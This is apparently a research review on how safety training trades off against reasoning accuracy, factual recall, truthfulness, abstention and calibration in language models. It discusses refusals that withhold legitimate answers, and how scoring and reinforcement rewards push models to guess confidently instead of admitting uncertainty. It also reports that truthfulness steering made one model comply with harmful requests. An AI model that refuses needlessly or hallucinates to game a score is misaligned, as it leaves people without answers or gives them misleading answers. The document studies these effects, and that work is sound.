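Training s1.1 on short refusals cut its average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary chat model from which s1.1 was built scored 40.8%, so s1.1 lost more accuracy than it had gained from learning to reason. Training on SafeChain instead reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model remained far more harmful than the one trained on short refusals.

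The researchers named this loss the "safety tax" and wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This definition attributes the whole drop to safety, even if other effects of the extra training caused some of it. For example, when the LIMO model was trained on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell by 8.1 points and its harmful answers became slightly *more* common. The model didn't become safer, so greater safety can't explain the lost accuracy. A control model trained on 1,000 harmless requests with equally short answers would have shown how much of the loss came from the refusals.

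Training on refusals with LoRA, which learns only a small correction to the weights, avoids most of the loss in accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, using the same short refusals on three smaller reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods made the models about equally safe. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, while the LoRA models stayed close to the originals. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little accuracy in programming, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

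The proposed explanation is that learning to refuse requires only a simple change to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning altered most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model in the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, but a LoRA correction with a single direction was enough to make it safe. The other changes were unnecessary and could interfere with weights that reasoning depends on. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also recommends LoRA for safety training, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

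The safety tax therefore looks like a side effect of the training method, at least for reasoning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer had this advantage when they added refusals to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so developers can't assume that LoRA protects every ability.

Mixing ordinary tasks into safety training also seems to matter for accuracy. *TRACE* (2026) trains a "safety patch", a set of weight changes that can be added to models that others have already fine-tuned. When the researchers left ordinary tasks out of either of the patch's two training phases, the MMLU score fell to 24.73%, about chance for questions with four options. Both versions got exactly this score, which suggests that they produced the same useless output, such as the same letter for every question, rather than that they had forgotten the same facts.

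None of these results measures recall of simple facts. GPQA requires scientific knowledge, but a model can also fail its questions by reasoning badly. The closest evidence on knowledge comes from *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026). Its method restored safe behavior in a medical version of Llama 3 8B while preserving the model's performance on medical exam questions.

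### Preferences for helpful and harmless answers

Training on human preferences usually combines harmlessness with helpfulness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations, and Anthropic combined the two sets of judgements in RLHF.

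When the prompt contained no worked examples, this training lowered the average score of small models on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense, but raised it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall. They also improved on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size. Harmlessness training may have contributed little to that gain, because the crowdworkers who judged helpfulness were told that "lying isn't helpful".

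The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as models grew. When Bai's team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, a reward model with 13 million parameters became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while one with 52 billion became 1.5% less accurate.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reported a worse result for truthfulness, using about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's collection. The study trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B, first by SFT on the preferred replies and then with either PPO or DPO. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, with most of the drop at SFT. The 25% appears to be a relative change, such as a fall from 32% to 24%, because the same summary lists a 150% increase in a bias score that can't exceed 1.

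Harmlessness training probably didn't cause this drop, because the training data mixed both kinds of preference and the models' toxicity barely changed. Li and colleagues point out that even the preferred replies were sometimes toxic. A toxicity detector flagged 5.7% of them, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Crowdworkers chose only the better of two replies, but SFT teaches a model to imitate the whole preferred reply, including its flaws. Models could learn factual errors in the same way.

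Li's team expects larger models to follow the same trend. Results from Bai's team give reason to doubt this, although Bai's team used a different procedure that did not include SFT on preferred replies.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic models trained only on helpfulness judgements and others trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Comparing the factual scores of these two groups would isolate the effect of the harmlessness data much better than the seven tests in the earlier paper, which compared models trained on both kinds of judgement with base models.

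### How refusals distort an accuracy score

Safety training can change a model's score on a factual test without changing its factual knowledge. Suppose a test has 160 ordinary questions and 40 on sensitive subjects such as drugs or weapons. Before safety training, a model answers every question and gets 120 ordinary and 20 sensitive ones right. Afterwards, it refuses 30 of the sensitive questions, including 15 it had answered correctly before, and its other answers stay the same.

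| Scoring rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal counts as wrong | 140/200 = 70.0% | 125/200 = 62.5% |
| Refusals drop out | 140/200 = 70.0% | 125/170 = 73.5% |
| Only questions that both versions answer | 125/170 = 73.5% | 125/170 = 73.5% |

The same change can look like forgetting, improved accuracy, or no change at all. Only the last row compares the two versions' knowledge fairly, and it doesn't cover the 30 questions the model now refuses. A pharmacist who needs one of those answers is still worse off because of the refusal.

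A test based on the probabilities of answer letters partly avoids the problem, because it can get an answer from a model that would have refused in conversation. Tests with written answers need a separate count of refusals. The main tables in *Safety Tax* don't include one, so it isn't clear how much of the lost accuracy came from bad reasoning and how much, if any, came from refusals to answer science or mathematics questions.

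Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two judges, one assessing whether replies were harmful and the other whether the model had complied. As researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions, it complied more often but its replies became less harmful. Small models often write incoherent replies, which the judges may misclassify, and the two measures agreed better in larger models. A paper that counts only refusals could still report that safety had worsened when a measure of harmfulness showed an improvement.

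### When greater truthfulness weakens refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied the opposite effect, how making a model more truthful changes its safety. They tested the chat version of Llama 3 8B with two published methods that adjust a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

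The team then built an adjustment whose strength they could vary. At the strongest setting, accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. A mild setting raised accuracy only to 15.6% and unsafe answers to 2.2%. The large gain in accuracy came with a large loss of safety, although an adjustment that strong may disturb much else in the model.

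To find the cause, the researchers looked at attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. They switched off one head at a time and classed it as contributing to hallucination if a wrong answer lost more probability than a right one. They used a similar method to identify the heads that contribute to refusal, and found a notable overlap between the two groups. Reducing the influence of the shared heads made the model more truthful but less likely to refuse.

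Their remedy separates the two functions within those heads. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into many simpler features, identifies features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. During later fine-tuning, the method removes the part of each update that would change those features:

new update = update − (projection of the update onto the refusal features)

If an update moves the model 3 units along a refusal feature and 4 units in an unrelated direction, only the 4 units remain.

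The team tested this by fine-tuning the Llama model on commonsense questions. The table shows the model's average accuracy on seven tests (mostly of common sense and reasoning), its score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and its unsafe answers.

| Model | Average accuracy | TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% |
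| Fine-tuned with protected refusal features | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% |

Protecting refusal lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points compared with LoRA and did not lower truthfulness. The 1.7-point gain over the original on TruthfulQA is small enough to be chance. Average accuracy was about 6 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports an advantage of about 19 points because it miscalculates the average of the seven scores for ordinary fine-tuning as 56.15% instead of 68.7%.

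Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that overly aggressive safety training can suppress a model's knowledge. They made a model more truthful and measured its safety, so their experiments don't test this directly. Lambert's team made a model safer, measured its knowledge, and found almost no loss of recall. Shared components can explain why a careless change to one behavior affects the other, but the protected version shows that this effect is avoidable.

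Part of the conflict also comes from the definition of truthfulness. Mahmoud's team counts needlessly withholding harmless information as a failure of truthfulness, so a model that refuses less can count as more truthful even if its answers are wrong. In the paper's example, the "truthful" model answers a question about crime with rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 for three groups. The repeated digits suggest the model invented the figures.

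Developers can also reward safety and factuality during pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a stronger model to judge possible continuations of each text. They report relative improvements of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety over standard pretraining. But the safety experiments used separate data, so a single model may not have made both gains.

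### Facts about groups and summaries of false claims

Efforts to avoid harm can affect accuracy even when a model doesn't refuse to answer. For example, a model that treats all groups alike may deny a real difference between them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built eight tests of this, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. Four are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four are about values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful.

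The first score, difference awareness, is the share of the first 1,000 questions on which the model picks the right group. The second, contextual awareness, is the number of those correct picks divided by the sum of the correct picks and the times the model wrongly distinguishes between groups in the other 1,000 questions. A model that picks the right group 600 times and wrongly distinguishes between groups 200 times scores 600/1,000, or 0.60, for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

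Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on Wang and colleagues' tests. Among ten chat models, those with higher MMLU scores had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues excluded refusals from the scoring, but this should have little effect because all ten models rarely refused.

The researchers then gave three of the larger models four different prompts meant to reduce bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, though the test on asylum claims was an exception. The effect was much larger on questions of value, but it also appeared on factual ones. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that neither men nor women were.

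Prompts, not training, caused these errors, and at least one told the model that considering any protected characteristic was illegal. The experiment shows that a broad instruction to be fair can override a fact the model has just stated correctly. Wang's team suspects that alignment training has a similar effect but didn't compare models with and without it.

Zahraei and colleagues did make that comparison for a different kind of accuracy, the faithfulness of summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents styled as reports on large studies. One document in each pair reached a conclusion that models accept, and the other reached the opposite one. A faithful summary had to report the conclusion as written, though the model could add a separate disclaimer. The difference in faithfulness between the two kinds of document measures how much a model's disagreement with a conclusion distorts its summary.

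After DPO, this gap was 21.8 percentage points in the model trained with safety data and 20.2 in the model trained without it. The difference was larger for some types of document. On documents about health misinformation, bad science and social bias, removing the safety data made summaries more faithful by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. On documents with ordinary factual or mathematical errors, removing it made summaries slightly less faithful.

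Safety data caused that 7.5-point drop in performance, but the model did not lose knowledge. When a model silently reverses a false medical claim, its output is medically correct but misrepresents the document, which matters to someone studying misinformation or checking what a patient reported. Most of the overall gap remained without the safety data, so that data can't be the main cause.

The problem is also partly avoidable. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs to favor faithful summaries of the disputed documents and reran only DPO, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

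### The missing calibration test

In the best controlled comparison, safety data caused almost no loss of factual recall in one model with 8 billion parameters. There is no equivalent result for calibration, because none of these experiments with added or removed safety data reports an ECE, a Brier score or an AUROC for the model's answers.

The indirect evidence is weak and mixed. RLHF hardly changed expected calibration error in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but training on Anthropic's preference data led to more confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. Neither experiment isolates the effect of harmlessness training.

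A direct test would be fairly easy because the necessary pair of models already exists. Zahraei's team evaluated a version of Tülu 3 8B that went through SFT without safety data. Researchers could give both models the same trivia questions, count refusals separately, and compare calibration on the questions that both answer.

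## Guessing or saying "I don't know"

Abstentions distort accuracy scores just as safety refusals do, and they can make up half of a model's replies on a hard factual test. OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA in its September 2025 post on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted answers | Right minus wrong |
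|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. If each error cancels out a right answer, as in the last column, both models score lower than if they had abstained on every question.

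GPT-5-thinking-mini's accuracy seems to have been lower because it abstained more often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reran both models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without an instruction to guess when unsure. With the instruction, GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

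If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, only 9% of the extra answers it gave with the instruction were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without it. So it had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Both runs used the same weights, so the prompt alone changed accuracy by 5.8 points, which is more than DPO or RLVR changed Tülu 3's PopQA score at any model size. A small drop in accuracy after training may only mean that the model guesses less often.

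### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the same four researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and that most tests then reward the model for filling those gaps with guesses.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The birthday of someone whose obituary appears once in the training text is an example. In a simplified setting where the training text contains no errors, the team proves that

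error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − δ − small terms

If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a base model with a small δ should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more likely texts and how often those texts occur in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, and they conclude that models that don't hallucinate should be "poorly calibrated". That conclusion depends on this unusual meaning of "calibrated". Suppose the training text states everyone's birthday and a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know". It makes no errors, yet δ is 1, the largest possible value, because the model never writes what the training text contains. If asked separately how likely a particular date is, the same model could still give a well-calibrated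 answer. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a model that abstains from having a good ECE or Brier score.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays at random will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, but its accuracy will still be higher than if it had abstained.

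The team reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, an abstention could score lower under the judge's instructions than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores, so the process may favour guessing without anyone intending it. The connection is more direct in RLVR, where the training reward is usually a score of this kind.

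### A penalty for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by taking off points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0, an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

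L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, a misprint that the later paper corrects.) With a penalty of 3, an answer 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one 70% likely has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9.

Such a rule rewards a model for abstaining when it should, but not for having exact probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 80% of one group of questions and 40% of another. With a threshold of 0.75, it should answer the first group and abstain on the second. A model with confidences of 0.99 and 0.70 would do that and get the best possible score, although it is overconfident by 19 and 30 points.

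Testing at many thresholds removes this weakness. One can give 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, which creates the same incentives as the penalty. If a model answers whenever its confidence c is above t, its average score on a question over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

(1 + y − (c − y)²)/2

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over many questions, this becomes half of 1 plus accuracy minus the Brier score. Exact confidence then pays, as it does with rewards for stated probabilities. The preprint calls the corresponding behavior, answering above each stated threshold and abstaining below it, "behavioral calibration".

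### Telling models the price of an error

If a test has a hidden penalty, even a well-calibrated model can't know when to abstain. The 2026 paper therefore proposes "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The net scores in the table are right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions.

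| Model | Accuracy: usual prompt | Accuracy: with check | Net score: usual prompt | Net score: with check | Net score: told the penalty | Net score: told the penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered accuracy but raised the net score in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Telling the models about the penalty also raised every net score, by 2 to 20 points, without any training.

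However, stating the penalty for an error was not enough when the penalty was large. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Better scoring can reward a model for abstaining, but the model still has to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they propose, with openly stated scoring rules, are less like normal use because users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "probably 1912" and treats a harmless slip like a dangerous error.

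There is also little direct evidence for the causal part of the argument. The four researchers show that common tests reward guessing and that a prompt can reduce guessing, but they didn't train two copies of a model under different scoring rules. OpenAI's post says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so developers don't always choose the model with the higher accuracy score.

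### What training for reasoning does to abstention

RLVR usually scores a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so it could make models guess more. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, however, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini abstained more often than the ordinary chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model notice when it doesn't know something. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, abstained on only 1% of the questions in the same test. These models differ in much more than reasoning, so none of the comparisons isolates its effect.

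A controlled experiment did find the expected drop in how often models say "I don't know". In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only right answers earned a reward. The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a necessary number missing. On one set of these, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other models' abstention rates also fell, in some cases by more than 80% of their starting value. The models weren't cautious to begin with, though, since the Qwen model answered most of these questions even before training.

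In a second run, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them. In the table, the figure before each arrow is from ordinary training, and the figure after it is from training that included unanswerable problems.

| Model | Abstained: unanswerable mathematics | Abstained: unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy: grade-school mathematics | Accuracy: competition mathematics (AMC) |
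|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, base | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The remedy worked in the three larger models, so the loss of abstention is mostly a side effect of what the training rewarded. But accuracy on the AMC problems fell by 3 to 10 points. That test has only 40 problems, each run eight times, but larger shares of unanswerable problems also lowered average accuracy. Llama's average fell from about 36% to 25% when half of the training problems were unanswerable. Some of that loss may come from having half as many solvable problems to learn from.

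The reward can hurt performance on solvable problems because it sometimes favors abstaining on them. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, and the model's best answer has a 5% chance of earning the reward. Abstaining earns 0.10 on average and answering earns 0.05, so the model should abstain, even though the problem is probably solvable. If the problem is certain to have an answer, abstaining earns nothing, while guessing might still earn the reward. The reward therefore trains a model to detect faulty questions rather than to abstain whenever its own knowledge is poor.

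The high abstention rates on factual questions are also ambiguous, because all of those questions are unanswerable and all the answerable questions in the experiment are mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would score 100% on the factual set. Testing the same models on ordinary trivia would settle this, but Shi and colleagues didn't report doing so.

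Their training involved neither human preferences nor safety data, so the results show that a reward for correct answers alone can make a model hallucinate more.

### Leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures both knowledge and abstention with a set of factual questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions. A revised version from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its hallucination rate is

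wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of all answers that are wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Figures in the table that Artificial Analysis didn't state are calculated from these definitions, so they are approximate.

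| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per hundred questions. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Fable gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, Fable scores higher than Carbon only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

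Models have improved a great deal on this test. When it came out in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. It got about 53% right but still got about 40% wrong. GPT-6 Astra leads with 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the results page for the original 6,000 questions.

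The hallucination rate can mislead when read alone, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The lowest rate on that page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

These results can't show how post-training affects abstention. Anthropic and Google trained Fable and Carbon on different data with different methods, and Artificial Analysis tested only the finished models. Carbon's abstentions could come from its preference data, from a reward for abstaining or from something else in its training. The results also don't show whether harmlessness training made either model more or less likely to guess.

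They do affect a widely watched ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's main index of model ability, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra guess raises the index only if it is at least about 60% likely to be right. If the index counted only accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right would raise it.

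However, the formula can lower a model's index score when the model gets more answers right. If a model with Fable's results replaced one abstention in ten with a right answer, its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 (about 69%) to 22/31 (about 71%). Its index score would fall slightly, although it had made no new errors. Counting errors as a share of all questions would avoid this.

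## Repairing a trained model

A cap on the DPO margin only helps developers who can still change the training. To recalibrate a finished, overconfident chat model, developers can mix its weights with those of the base model, rescale its probabilities or train it further. Each method has different drawbacks.

### Averaging the weights

A tuned model has the same architecture as its base model, so each of its weights has a counterpart there. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, combined the two sets of weights:

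mixed weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

The mixing coefficient λ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned one. If training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, that weight is 0.29 in the mixture with λ = 0.9. The main experiments follow an arc between the two models, but a straight line gives nearly the same results. Mixing requires no further training and can run without a graphics processor.

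The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and a higher score means a safer model.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
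| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Tuning raised this model's ECE from 0.02 to 0.53 and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points. The halfway mixture was more accurate than either the original or the tuned model, and it reversed about half of the rise in ECE.

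Llama 3.1 8B recovered more. On BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the tuned model had an accuracy of 50.7% and an ECE of 0.198, while the mixture with λ = 0.9 had an accuracy of 51.0% and an ECE of 0.074. The difference in accuracy could be chance, but the mixture clearly didn't sacrifice accuracy for better calibration. On GPQA, the mixture with λ = 0.7 was 3.9 points more accurate than the tuned model, and its ECE was 0.065 instead of 0.320.

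These results are evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and calibration. If a mixture is both more accurate and better calibrated than the tuned model, the tuned model's loss of calibration was not necessary for its accuracy, at least on that test. A mixture can also beat the base model on both measures. On BBH, the base version of Gemma 3 27B had an accuracy of 61.7% and an ECE of 0.049, while the mixture with λ = 0.2 had 65.3% and 0.037.

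Hu and colleagues reported no Brier score or AUROC, so mixing may have lowered the model's confidence in all answers without making that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is also unclear why mixtures can be more accurate than both parent models. They suggest that tuning pushes a model into a narrow region of low loss and that averaging moves it back towards a broader one, but they offer no formal theory.

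### Lost instruction-following and safety

None of the mixtures scored as high on IFEval as the tuned model it was made from. Hu and colleagues recommend λ = 0.5 as a simple default, but that setting would lower Gemma 3 12B's IFEval score by about 30 points. The Llama mixture that did so well on BBH scored 39% on IFEval, compared with 73% for the tuned model. The tradeoff was better for Gemma 3 27B. With λ = 0.9, it lost 3 points on IFEval, and its ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.478 to 0.341.

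The size of these losses is uncertain because the IFEval results are erratic. With λ = 0.6, the arc and the straight line gave Qwen2.5 7B almost the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro (45.5% and 45.6%) but IFEval scores of 53% and 33%. Models this similar should not differ that much, so the test conditions may have varied. A difference in prompting could also explain why so much of Llama's change, in both ECE and IFEval, came between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The chat template alone can raise a model's ECE, and the paper's description of its tests doesn't mention one. Gemma's ECE rose steadily from the base model onwards, so its recovery doesn't depend on the change between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

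Moving a model a tenth of the way back to its base model sharply reduced its safety score on ToxiGen, from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma 3 12B and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. At larger λ, up to 0.5, Gemma's score stayed at about 43, which may be the lowest the test can register. Scores on WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, changed by only a few points, so mixing doesn't seem to release much hidden knowledge. Neither test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

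Hu and colleagues argue that mixing creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no mixture is less safe than that. The second point isn't quite right, since all nine Qwen mixtures in their own table scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. The first point is reasonable if the worry is malicious users, but it doesn't address the risk to a company's customers who are given a mixture instead of the tuned model.

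Mixing also requires both sets of weights. The developer of a closed model could do it, but its customers couldn't.

### Rescaling without labelled answers

Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues tried on Anthropic's early models, doesn't change the model's weights or its top answer. Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on questions with known answers. If they use that temperature only to measure the model's confidence, the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests exactly as before.

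The method still works on much newer models. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled answers, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) replaces the labels with the base model's confidence. Its method, DACA, sets the temperature to bring the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, using only questions on which both models give the same answer.

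The other questions push the temperature too high. Suppose the base model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, while the tuned model gives B 0.91 and the others 0.03 each. Raising the temperature flattens the tuned model's probabilities, but B remains the most likely option, so its probability can't fall below 0.25. The base model gives B only 0.2. The closest match is therefore 0.25 for every option, which requires an infinite temperature. Because the same temperature applies to all questions, a few cases like this make the model underconfident everywhere.

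The base model's confidence is also the wrong target for the tuned model's when the two models choose different answers. The base model's 0.5 estimates how likely A is to be right, but the tuned model answered B, perhaps because it has become better at the task. When both models choose the same answer, the base model's confidence estimates the chance that this answer is right, and the tuned model's confidence should match that chance.

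On MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086 and its Brier score from 0.235 to 0.154. DACA can also use a different model's base version as the reference. With the small base version of Gemma 3 12B, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.212 to 0.070. Customers of a closed model can therefore use DACA if they can see the model's answer probabilities.

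Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive training stages, again on MedMCQA:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO made calibration much worse, but after a repair that used a single number, all three models had practically the same Brier score. DPO and RLVR therefore seem to have done no lasting damage to calibration on this test. The table has no row for the base model, so the effect of SFT cannot be determined from it.

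### Using the questions on which the models disagree

DACA discards a lot of data because it drops the questions on which the tuned model and its base model disagree. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical tuned model disagreed with its base model on 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Adding back about half of the discarded questions improved calibration, but adding back nearly all of them reduced the benefit.

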